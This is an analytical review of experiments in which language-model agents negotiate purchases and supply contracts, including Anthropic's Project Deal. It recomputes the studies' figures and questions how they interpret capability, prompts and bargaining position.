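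| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Average payment | Change, printed | Change, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $1,423,090 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $1,452,699 | +2.09% | +2.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | $1,454,633 | +2.09% | +2.22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $1,438,834 | +1.10% | +1.11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $1,221,980 | −14.13% | −14.13% |
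| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | $1,314,796 | −7.62% | −7.61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | $1,325,570 | −6.94% | −6.85% |

Two of the printed percentages are wrong by more than rounding can explain. The buyer using Qwen2.5-7B overpaid by 2.22 percent, not the printed 2.09, and the seller using Qwen2.5-14B lost 6.85 percent, not 6.94. Neither error changes the conclusion that weak buyers paid about 1 to 2 percent more and weak sellers took in about 7 to 14 percent less.

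The bigger problem is that expensive houses account for nearly all the money in the dollar averages. The average payment is $1.4 million, even though the set includes phones and family cars. The extra 1.1 percent that Qwen2.5-14B paid comes to almost $16,000 per case, more than half the price of a Camry. The results of the electronics sales hardly affect these figures.

The average discounts appear to give every product equal weight. By that measure, a buyer using GPT-3.5 got 2.99 percent off instead of 6.11, so it paid 97.01 instead of 93.89 for a product listed at 100. That is 3.3 percent more, compared with 2.1 percent when houses dominate the calculation. The commonly quoted 2 percent is probably too low for somebody shopping for ordinary goods.

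Both versions use only the 39 cases that ended in a deal in all seven pairings. A case is apparently a combination of a product and a budget, and each pairing had 250 of them. Comparing the same cases keeps a model from looking good by closing only the easy ones, but it also leaves out every case in which a mismatch caused the talks to fail. Most of the 39 probably had budgets at or above the retail price, since a buyer with a mid-level budget would need a discount of about 10 percent to stay within it, and GPT-3.5 averaged only 3 percent. The results may therefore not hold for buyers who are short of money.

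### A small loss of revenue can be a large loss of profit

*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that weaker sellers lost up to 14 percent in profit, and Gilbert + Tobin repeat the figure. The 14 percent is actually a fall in the price paid, which is the seller's revenue. Profit must have fallen by a much larger percentage, because the seller's costs stayed the same.

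The next table applies the average discounts to a product that retails for 100 and is assumed to cost the seller 80, as with the Camry.

| Buyer | Seller | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 93.89 | 13.89 | 6.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.01 | 17.01 | 2.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 82.65 | 2.65 | 17.35 |

When GPT-3.5 replaces DeepSeek-R1 as the seller, revenue falls by 12 percent and profit falls by 81 percent. When it replaces DeepSeek-R1 as the buyer, the price rises by only 3.3 percent, but the buyer loses half of its discount.

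The 81 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed cost. If the product cost 70 instead of 80, profit would fall from 23.89 to 12.65, or by 47 percent. The products in the study had different margins, which GPT-4o had estimated, so no single figure applies to all of them. But for retailers with thin margins, a weak agent is clearly a greater risk than the 14 percent figure suggests.

The example also helps explain why weak buyers seemed to lose so little. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settle close to the retail price, so a weak buyer can lose at most 6 more points before it pays full price, while a weak seller can give up nearly 14 points before it reaches its cost.

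### Broken budgets and other expensive errors

Agents also made mistakes largely unrelated to how well they haggled. The prompts prohibited the buyer from exceeding its budget and the seller from selling below cost. The table gives the percentage of all negotiations in which each model broke its limit.

| Model | Over budget, as buyer | Below cost, as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |
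| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |

The three weakest models did worst in both columns. (Zhu and colleagues put GPT-3.5 above 10 percent as a buyer in their text, which does not match their table.) Among the others, the better negotiators were not consistently more obedient; o3 got the best discounts but broke its budget over seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues also combined all the error types into a risk index and found a correlation of −0.67 with negotiation skill, but six models are too few to rule out chance.

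Buyers with little to spend face a higher risk than these percentages indicate, because all the violations occurred at the three budget levels below the retail price. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 18.7 percent of negotiations at the mid level and 20.2 percent at the low level, according to Gilbert + Tobin. Gilbert + Tobin and Stanford HAI both describe an agent that paid $900 for a phone on a budget of $500, but that example is an illustration in the paper, not a measured result.

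Some buyer agents with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, although that price was available to them. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of these conversations and found that the seller commonly asked early on how much the buyer could spend, the buyer told it, and the seller then made offers close to that amount. For example, a buyer with a budget of 120 might pay 110 for a product that retails at 100. The deal is within budget, but the buyer loses money if the same product is on sale elsewhere for 100. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never paid more than the retail price, and the other four models did at least occasionally.

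Zhu and colleagues describe this as a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary. That instruction appears in their summary of the prompt but not in the full prompt in the appendix. If the agents never received it, the result shows only that weak models don't keep a budget secret without being told to, which a better prompt might fix.

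Revealing a limit does not always cost a negotiator money. *Used Car Salesbots?* tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, the seller got less than half the surplus. With Claude Opus 4.7, the seller's share was 41 points below the buyer's. Game theory predicts the opposite, and the result suggests that newer models often fail to use such knowledge, or choose not to.

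*Deadlock* was another common error, especially for Qwen2.5-7B with a low budget. The buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. This wastes time and computation but harms the buyer less than the other errors. When the budget is below the seller's cost, there should be no deal anyway.

Zhu and colleagues also report that buyers with larger budgets settled too early. The average discount was nearly 9 points lower at the highest budget than at the lowest. But some of that gap comes from the budget limits themselves. A buyer with a budget of 90 can only buy a product listed at 100 at a discount of at least 10 percent, while a buyer with 120 can pay full price. Since the average includes only completed deals, it would rise as budgets fell even if every agent bargained in the same way. A fairer test would compare only the retail and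 high budgets, because both let the buyer pay full price.

### Strong opponents or weak agents?

Jiaxin Pei, one of the paper's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that "stronger agents can exploit weaker ones to get a better deal". If so, a weak agent should do much worse against a strong opponent than against another weak one. The seven pairings can't show this because none matches two weak agents.

In the full tournament, all nine buyers, including GPT-3.5 itself, got discounts within 2.6 points of each other when GPT-3.5 was the seller. That allows a rough estimate for the 39 cases, where DeepSeek-R1 got 17.35 percent off from GPT-3.5. If the spread was as narrow there, GPT-3.5 would have got at least 14.75 percent off from its own copy. DeepSeek-R1 gave its own copy only 6.11 percent off, so at least three quarters of the 11-point difference between the two sellers would have remained even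 with GPT-3.5, the weakest buyer, buying from itself. GPT-3.5 seems to have sold cheaply to everyone.

Weak buyers show a similar pattern. GPT-3.5's discount was 3.1 points smaller than DeepSeek-R1's when both bought from DeepSeek-R1, and at most 2.6 points smaller when both bought from GPT-3.5, so its disadvantage was about the same against a strong or a weak seller. This comparison mixes two sets of negotiations and is only an estimate, but it gives little support to the idea that the strong model had found a way to exploit the weak one in particular. The tournament by Bergemann and colleagues provides better evidence of such exploitation, because only o3 got GPT-4.1 to sell below cost.

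The strong model in these pairings was also a flawed negotiator. Cosentino and colleagues found that DeepSeek models, when selling in negotiations over several issues, tended to concede without getting anything of value in return. The baseline therefore shows how two equally able agents fared, but not necessarily what either side could have got by bargaining competently.

The weak models were already old when the study appeared. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and few people would have chosen it to make a purchase in 2025. Zhu and colleagues imagine a shopper whose agent runs on a phone and a merchant whose agent runs in a data centre. The gap in ability between the two agents could well persist as both improve. But how much the shopper loses depends on how small models behave at the time, which can't be determined from figures for GPT-3.5.

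Zhu and colleagues did little to tune the prompts because they wanted to see how the models behave with minimal guidance. This setup reasonably approximates a careless user. A careful user could prevent some of the losses without buying a better model. Software outside the agent can refuse any payment over the budget, and Gilbert + Tobin mention that the startup PayOS already lets users cap what an agent may spend. A similar check could block purchases above the retail price, but it would not help a buyer agent that stops bargaining at 97 when it could have had the product for 94.

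## Comparisons with economic theory and with scripted opponents

A model may do well against another model partly because its opponent negotiates badly, and even a round-robin tournament can't show what share a competent buyer should have kept. To find that out, researchers need a reference point that stays the same whichever models are playing. They can calculate what two perfectly rational bargainers would agree on, or replace one model with a program whose rules they wrote.

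A reference point also helps to separate the value a better agent *creates*, by finding a deal that raises the combined gain, from the value it *captures*, by getting a larger share of that gain. The difference matters to anyone with a weak agent, who has little to fear from an opponent that only creates value.

### A supply contract with a hidden fact

In the experiment by Liang and Xu, a manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit and a retailer sells it for $60. They bargain over the quantity and the total payment. The retailer expects to sell about 80 units in half of the negotiations and about 40 in the other half. The retailer knows which case it is in, while the manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely.

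An extra unit costs $30 to make and brings in $60 if it sells and nothing if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering if its chance of selling is at least half. The best order is 80 units when demand is strong, for a total gain of about $2,161, and 40 units when demand is weak, for a total gain of about $961. The quantity determines the total gain and the payment divides it between the parties, so value creation and value capture can be measured separately.

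Each agent also has a *patience*, a number between 0 and 1 by which its profit is multiplied for every round of delay. At a patience of 0.9, a profit of 100 agreed in the second round counts as 90. The prompt gives both agents both patience values.

Liang and Xu tested nine models, one from each of three tiers at OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main block, every model bargained with a copy of itself 240 times. The rest of the 9,840 negotiations paired different models or varied the set-up.

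### What two rational bargainers would do

The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other, and revises those beliefs sensibly whenever the other side makes a move. Liang and Xu took the equilibrium from a 2015 model by Feng, Lai and Lu, but derived the case in which the buyer opens.

Suppose the seller knows the demand, both sides have a patience of 0.9, and the buyer proposes first. If the seller refuses, it becomes the proposer one round later, in the same position the buyer holds now, so the buyer only has to offer what that position is worth after the delay. The buyer therefore keeps 52.6 percent and offers the seller 47.4 percent, which is nine tenths of 52.6. The seller gains nothing by waiting, so it accepts at once. If the buyer's patience drops to 0.4, the buyer can keep only about 16 percent, even when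 it proposes first.

The hidden demand adds a temptation. A buyer with strong demand could pretend that its demand is weak, order 40 units and pay the lower price that goes with them. It would have less to sell, but it would be almost certain to sell all of it, which is worth an extra $239. Liang and Xu's formulas give these profits for a strong-demand buyer that proposes first to a seller with a patience of 0.9:

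| Buyer's patience | Orders 80 honestly | Pretends and orders 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1,137 | $745 |
| 0.4 | $338 | $390 |

An impatient buyer with strong demand has a reason to pretend its demand is weak, but a patient one does not. An impatient buyer whose demand really is weak therefore has to order slightly fewer than 40 units to be believed, because cutting the order costs a pretender more. When the seller opens, the strong-demand buyer accepts the first offer and the weak-demand buyer makes a counteroffer. In equilibrium, bargaining takes 1.25 rounds on average and wastes almost nothing.

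The models took 2.98 rounds on average. Sellers who made the first offer tended to propose about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither kind of buyer. Another language model classified the buyers' moves and labelled 13.8 percent of strong-demand buyers' moves as pretending, compared with 1.3 percent of weak-demand buyers' moves. But strong-demand buyers pretended least often when they were impatient, even though that is when pretending benefits them. The equilibrium therefore describes the models' behaviour poorly, though it is useful as a benchmark.

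### What the stronger models improved

The table shows how each tier did when its models bargained with copies of themselves. The first results column gives *efficiency*, the percentage of the largest possible total gain that the two sides achieved.

| Tier | Efficiency | Efficiency after the cost of delay | Rounds | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
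| Middle | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Cheapest (baseline) | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

The first column supports Liang and Xu's conclusion that capability creates value. The flagships lose their advantage in the second column because they bargained for longer. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, fell to 50.8 percent, below every model in the cheapest tier. Whether delay should count is debatable, because a round between two programs takes seconds and few purchases lose a tenth of their value in that time. Liang and Xu treat the second column as a stress test, and the first is probably the better guide to real procurement.

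GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B account for most of the cheapest tier's poor results. They reached efficiencies of 84.6 and 89.8 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 98.7 percent, level with Qwen3-Max. The gap in loss-making contracts is wider, with rates of 36.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0 percent for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only reasoning model of the three, so reasoning may matter more here than price tier.

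The comparison is cleaner within one generation of Alibaba's models, where reliability rose with size. The share of loss-making contracts fell from 5.4 percent for Qwen3-14B to 1.7 percent for Qwen3-32B and zero for Qwen3-Max, while efficiency rose from 94.1 to 96.1 to 98.7 percent. However, this comparison covers only three models, and Alibaba has not disclosed the size of the largest.

When a weak agent agrees to a loss-making contract by mistake, most of what it loses goes to the other side. Liang and Xu count such contracts as a failure to create value, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. A buyer with weak demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left a small profit, when it actually meant a loss of $239. The quantity was right, so the contract would create the full $961. The seller would receive all of that plus the buyer's $239, or $1,200. In the cheapest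 tier, loss-making contracts account for only 1.65 of the 9 points of lost efficiency, and failed deals and wrong quantities account for the rest.

### A stronger and a weaker model from OpenAI

Liang and Xu also had GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time, bargain with the mid-tier GPT-5-mini. Each row averages 240 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
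|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 | $1,534 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | $1,493 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | $1,504 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 | $1,432 |

GPT-5.2 earned $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. The total surplus was almost the same in both pairings, so the $251 difference came from how the models split it. Averaged over both roles, GPT-5.2 took about 59 percent of the surplus. As a seller, it also held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did.

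However, almost all of the advantage came when GPT-5.2 was the buyer. As a buyer, it earned $217 more from GPT-5-mini than from a copy of itself, but as a seller it earned only $5 more. Zhu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in consumer goods. Here both sides made binding offers, so the rules can't explain the asymmetry, but a single pair of models can't show that it holds generally.

### Provider as a rival explanation

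Liang and Xu then paired the three flagships with each other. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, in percent, and includes the results of each model against a copy of itself for comparison.

| Buyer | from GPT-5.2 | from Gemini 3 Pro | from Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3 | 53.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1 | 61.2 | 91.4 |

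Qwen3-Max was by far the weakest seller. Against the other two flagships, it kept 27 percent of the surplus on average, while GPT-5.2 kept 43 percent and Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning took account of both sides' patience, and its opening offers claimed 82 to 92 percent of the surplus. GPT-5.2's reasoning was about fair splits and covering its costs, while Qwen3-Max mostly added a margin to its cost.

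Liang and Xu call Gemini 3 Pro the strongest flagship in these pairings, with an average of 67 percent as a buyer. But that average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the worst seller, while Qwen3-Max's own average does not. When buyers faced the same seller, Qwen3-Max always got the largest share. Lower general ability would presumably have hurt Qwen3-Max in both roles, so a habit tied to the role better explains why it was the best buyer but the worst seller.

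The buyer's advantage also grew with capability. When Alibaba's models bargained with their own copies, the seller kept 47 percent in the cheapest tier, 33 percent in the middle tier and 9 percent in the top tier. The advantage doesn't depend on persuasion either, since Qwen3-Max's split barely changed when Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers. But chat matters a good deal for some models. Without it, the buyer's share rose from 40 to 64 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

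Liang and Xu go further and write that a provider's profile can override capability. Their design doesn't quite test that, because all three models in the table are flagships and no cheap model from one provider negotiated with an expensive one from another. They did show that models of the same rank can divide a surplus very unevenly, and that the direction of the imbalance depends on which model sells. Reversing the roles moved the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points across providers and by 17 points between the two OpenAI models. The stronger of two models from one provider can still get better terms, as happened with the Claude models in Anthropic's Project Deal.

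### Why patience "explains" 90 percent

Liang and Xu calculate that patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the surplus was split, and capability for 8 percent. But the four factors they considered (patience, model tier, the buyer's demand, and who made the first offer) together explain only 15.4 percent of the total variation in the buyer's share, leaving nearly 85 percent unexplained. Patience contributes 13.8 of those 15.4 percentage points.

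The model's provider was not one of the four factors, though it probably matters about as much as patience. The buyer's average share was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 for Google's and 70 for Alibaba's. The averages for the four patience settings were 40, 51, 52 and 71 percent. The provider averages are slightly more spread out, so adding provider to the calculation would have cut patience's share of the explained variation roughly in half.

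The 8 percent for capability is even easier to misread, because readers can infer very little from it about what happens when a strong agent meets a weak one. The calculation uses only negotiations between a model and its own copy, in which both sides become more capable together and neither can gain an edge. It also excludes loss-making contracts, where a weak model's errors changed the split most.

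The range of patience settings matters too. An agent with a patience of 0.4 loses 60 percent of its profit with each round of delay, which is far more pressure than most buyers face. If the settings had run from 0.85 to 0.95, patience would almost certainly have explained less.

Still, the models clearly reacted to the stated numbers. Buyers got 71 percent of the surplus when they were patient and the seller was not, and 40 percent in the opposite case. The equilibrium shares are about 91 and 13 percent, so the split moved in the predicted direction but less than half as far. A principal can use this, since the number in the prompt need not match the real cost of waiting. With five of the nine models, buyers who lost little by waiting did better when the prompt understated their patience. These gains are probably overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing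 the results. But the wording of a prompt can evidently change the split as much as a better model does, so the prompt writer's skill is another rival explanation.

When Liang and Xu removed patience from the prompts, negotiations took longer, but efficiency and the ranking of the three providers stayed the same.

### An opponent that follows a script

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, replaced the second language model with a program. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the program has a hidden type, which consists of its price limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent under test has to infer this type from offers and messages, while the evaluator has access to it from the start.

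In each round the program accepts, walks away, or moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit. For example, a program selling at 100 with a limit of 60 might move a fifth of the remaining distance each time, asking 92 and then 85.60. Urgency makes it concede faster and an aggressive stance makes it concede more slowly, but it never goes past its limit. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but does not influence the prices.

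Because the rules are known, Zhang and colleagues could calculate how well an ideal player would do against the same program. They ran 13 agents through the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no acceptable price. The table shows some of the results where a deal was possible, along with those of a simple rule that moves 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

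| Agent | Share of surplus, failed deals as zero | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% |
| Simple rule | 38.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% |

Twelve of the 13 agents closed at least 95 percent of the feasible deals, yet their shares ranged from 52 to 69 percent. Every agent faced the same program, which doesn't make mistakes, so a poor opponent can't explain that gap. GPT-4o-mini, the only older model, did half as well as the simple rule. The very large difference between it and the newer models fits a general effect of capability, but the order among the recent models is harder to interpret. For example, Google's Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, did exactly as well as the company's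 flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what the errors would cost a merchant in 192 simulated purchases for resale. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best simple rule, and missed 29 percent of the available profit. GPT-4o-mini missed 80 percent. It declined two thirds of the purchases and lost money on about a third of those it made.

Even the best agents got only about 77 percent of what the ideal player would have gotten. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues gave some agents correct probabilities for the program's hidden type. This closed 1 percent of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the actual type closed the gap completely. The strong models could use the type when they were told it, but had trouble acting on probabilities. GPT-4o-mini made little use of either, and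 98 percent of its gap remained even after it was told the type.

All 13 agents did worse, by 1 to 6 points, when the program's messages contained genuine clues to its stance. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the agents to concede too much. Nothing an agent writes changes the program's prices, so an agent gets no credit in this benchmark for being good at persuading people or other models.

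### Information that did not help its owner

Cosentino and colleagues tested a related skill in a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour, warranty and service. Both agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A score of 0 means the deal is no better for the agent than walking away, and a score of 1 means it is the agent's ideal contract. Each row covers 100 trials.

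| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Combined | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069, more than three times the standard error. The seller lost 0.044, which is small enough that it could be chance. Knowing what the buyer wanted did not help the seller.

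The seller understood the list but used it to please the buyer. A seller that gave up its preferred car model or interior got almost the same price, within $1,000, as one that didn't. The combined score rose slightly, so the information created some value, but the seller gained none of it.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by requiring each agent to list something it would give and something it wanted in return before every offer. Having both agents make these lists raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 percent and did not make the deals more efficient. Each proposal looked sensible, but the two sides' proposals were often incompatible.

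Alibaba's models also conceded readily as sellers in Liang and Xu's experiments, so part of this may be specific to that provider, although DeepSeek's models conceded in a similar way. The contracts include a warranty, but it only counts toward a score. No car ever breaks down, so the experiment can't show whether either agent understood what the warranty would be worth.

The newer models in *Used Car Salesbots?* had the same difficulty with simpler information, the other side's limit. The benchmark is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which in these sales is an even split. When both sides knew both limits, sellers got between 43 and 50 percent of the surplus, close to the prediction. Knowing more than the other side hurt both buyers and sellers. When only the buyer knew both limits, the seller finished 25 to 36 points ahead, because the buyer conceded towards the seller's high opening price.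 The small Qwen3.5-9B handled this information no worse than Claude Opus 4.7, but the Claude models ran without extended reasoning, which may have hurt their performance.

### Models that ignored their own leverage

A negotiator's position can be strong for reasons other than information. For example, a seller with several interested buyers can wait longer than one who needs cash. *LLM Rationalis?* tested whether four small OpenAI models take this into account when selling a house with price limits of $225,000 and $235,000. Each model bargained with a copy of itself.

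In the basic version, the median price among people was $230,000, the midpoint of the bargaining range. Two of the models settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer all the gains from the deal. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the four, came closest to the human result at $228,500.

The prompts then gave one side a strong or weak position. A strong seller had plenty of interest and no hurry, while a weak one had to sell in a recession. A strong buyer had other houses to choose from, and a weak one had a growing family and no alternative. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the prompts also described the house:

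| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Economic theory predicts that a seller in a strong bargaining position will get a higher price than one in a weak position, and that a buyer in a strong position will pay less. Only GPT-4.1 mini's buyers fit this pattern. With o4-mini, the seller who had to sell got almost $9,000 more than the seller who could wait.

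The prompts may partly explain this result. Only the weak seller's prompt named $240,000 as its preferred price, and both buyers' prompts set a target of $225,000, which is also the seller's limit. There were also no human results for the unequal versions, and people might respond to them less than one would expect.

Liang and Xu's models responded when the prompt gave both sides a number for patience and a formula that used it. The smaller models in this paper had only a story about one side's circumstances, which is closer to what a real principal would provide.

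### Creating value or taking it

The OpenAI pairings in Liang and Xu allow a rough estimate of how much of a better model's advantage is new value and how much is taken from the other side. Suppose two firms both use GPT-5-mini and trade with each other, each acting as the buyer half the time. One upgrades to GPT-5.2, and later the other does too.

| Who uses GPT-5.2 | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Total |
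|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $716 | $716 | $1,432 |
| First firm only | $878 | $621 | $1,499 |
| Both | $767 | $767 | $1,534 |

The first firm to upgrade gains $162 per contract. About $67 of that is new value, and the other $95 comes from the second firm, which bears this loss as long as it keeps the weaker model. If the second firm also upgrades, each firm ends up $51 better off than at the start. Both readings of capability are therefore partly right for this pair, but more of the first firm's gain is captured from the second firm than newly created.

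The proportions would differ in other negotiations. Two copies of GPT-5-mini already achieve 94 percent of the possible total in this contract, so a stronger agent can add little to that total. A contract with more terms would leave more room for improvement, while in a sale over price alone nearly all of a strong agent's advantage has to come at its opponent's expense.

A wider gap in capability would probably shift the balance further towards capture. GPT-4o-mini signed loss-making contracts in over a third of its deals with a copy of itself, and it also lost money on many purchases from a program that was not trying to exploit it. A flagship model bargaining against it would gain at least some of what it lost, and might also cause further losses, as o3 did in the price tournament. However, neither Liang and Xu nor Zhang and colleagues tested a flagship against a model that weak.

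## A trial with real goods, and reports from deployed systems

In the experiments so far, the agents worked for imaginary buyers and sellers whose limits the researchers had made up. In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude models trade real goods for employees at its San Francisco office, in a week-long classified market described in *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it charges more for the model that did better. The blogger dgallitelli, who went through the project's 11-page statistical appendix, notes that Anthropic did not register its analysis plan in advance and has not released the data.

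### Four copies of one market

Sixty-nine employees volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned each person's answers into a prompt for their agent. Each person had a budget of $100. Afterwards, the company paid them that amount as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

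The agents traded on Slack, the company's chat system. Software repeatedly picked an agent at random, and that agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents had no fixed protocol for offers and worked out everything in ordinary language. No employee could step in once trading began.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged goods only in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so no goods changed hands in deals between Opus and Haiku agents.

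The copies allow a fairer comparison of prices between models. In a single market, the people with Opus might happen to own nicer things or ask for more money. With several copies, the same item can be offered once through Opus and once through Haiku, with the same owner, condition and instructions. Owners were assigned a model at random in each mixed market, so the model was not systematically related to anything else.

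The same buyer, for example, paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. The Opus agent opened at $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while the Haiku agent opened at $40 and a buyer bargained it down. The opening price seems to have mattered, as it did in the tournaments, but so did the luck of having rival bidders. These two effects can't be separated using a single item, so the estimates average over many.

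### What the stronger model was worth

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the two models were equivalent. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | the two mixed markets |
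| Chance that an item sells | +6.63 points | 0.057 | 1,150 listings in the mixed markets |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 | 782 deals in all four markets |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 | the same 782 deals |
| Price received as seller, paired test | +$3.64 | 0.011 | 44 items |

The paired test takes the items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, and averages the price difference. The other two price estimates come from a regression that compares each sale with the usual price of the same item and separates the effect of the buyer's model from that of the seller's. The regression can use only the 161 items that sold at least twice. The all-Opus markets provide no comparison between models, but they improve the estimate of each item's usual price.

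The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so a difference of $2.68 or $2.45 is about a fifth of the median price. According to dgallitelli's counts from the appendix, Opus agents made 208 sales and 219 purchases in the mixed markets. If these agents represented about half of the participants, each made roughly three sales and three purchases per market. The better prices were then worth about $16 to each person they represented, on about $120 of trade.

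In Project Deal, where either side could name a binding price, Opus helped buyers and sellers by nearly the same amount. In the earlier study of consumer goods by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, only the seller could name one, and weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers. The difference between the two results gives some support to the suspicion that the earlier study's rules produced much of its asymmetry.

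Nobody recorded the most that each buyer would have paid for each item, so these prices can't be turned into surplus shares.

### New trades, or trades taken from others?

When one employee gets a better price, a colleague loses by the same amount. The two extra deals may not have involved such a loss, because a trade that would not otherwise have happened can leave both sides better off. But an Opus agent might also have taken a bargain before a Haiku agent could.

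If the Opus agents' extra deals were new rather than taken from Haiku agents, the all-Opus markets should have had more deals than the mixed ones. By dgallitelli's count, the two mixed markets had 364 deals, or about 5.3 per person, which leaves 418 for the two all-Opus markets, or about 6.1 per person. Giving Opus to the other half of the participants therefore raised the average by 0.8. It should have risen by about 1.0 if every extra deal was new, and not at all if every extra deal was taken from a Haiku agent.

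This is a very rough result, though it looks like good news for people who worry about weak agents. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, so the other must have had 232, even though the only planned difference was that employees could watch the first one on Slack. That gap of 46 deals is almost twice the average gap between the all-Opus and mixed markets.

An extra deal is not always a gain. By the same counts, nearly 60 percent of the Opus agents' additional deals were purchases, which help only if the person wants the item. In the market whose deals were carried out, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

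### The $24 average

In the most quoted comparison from Project Deal, Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid Opus sellers $18.63. dgallitelli gives the averages for all four pairings in the mixed markets.

| Seller | Buyer | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

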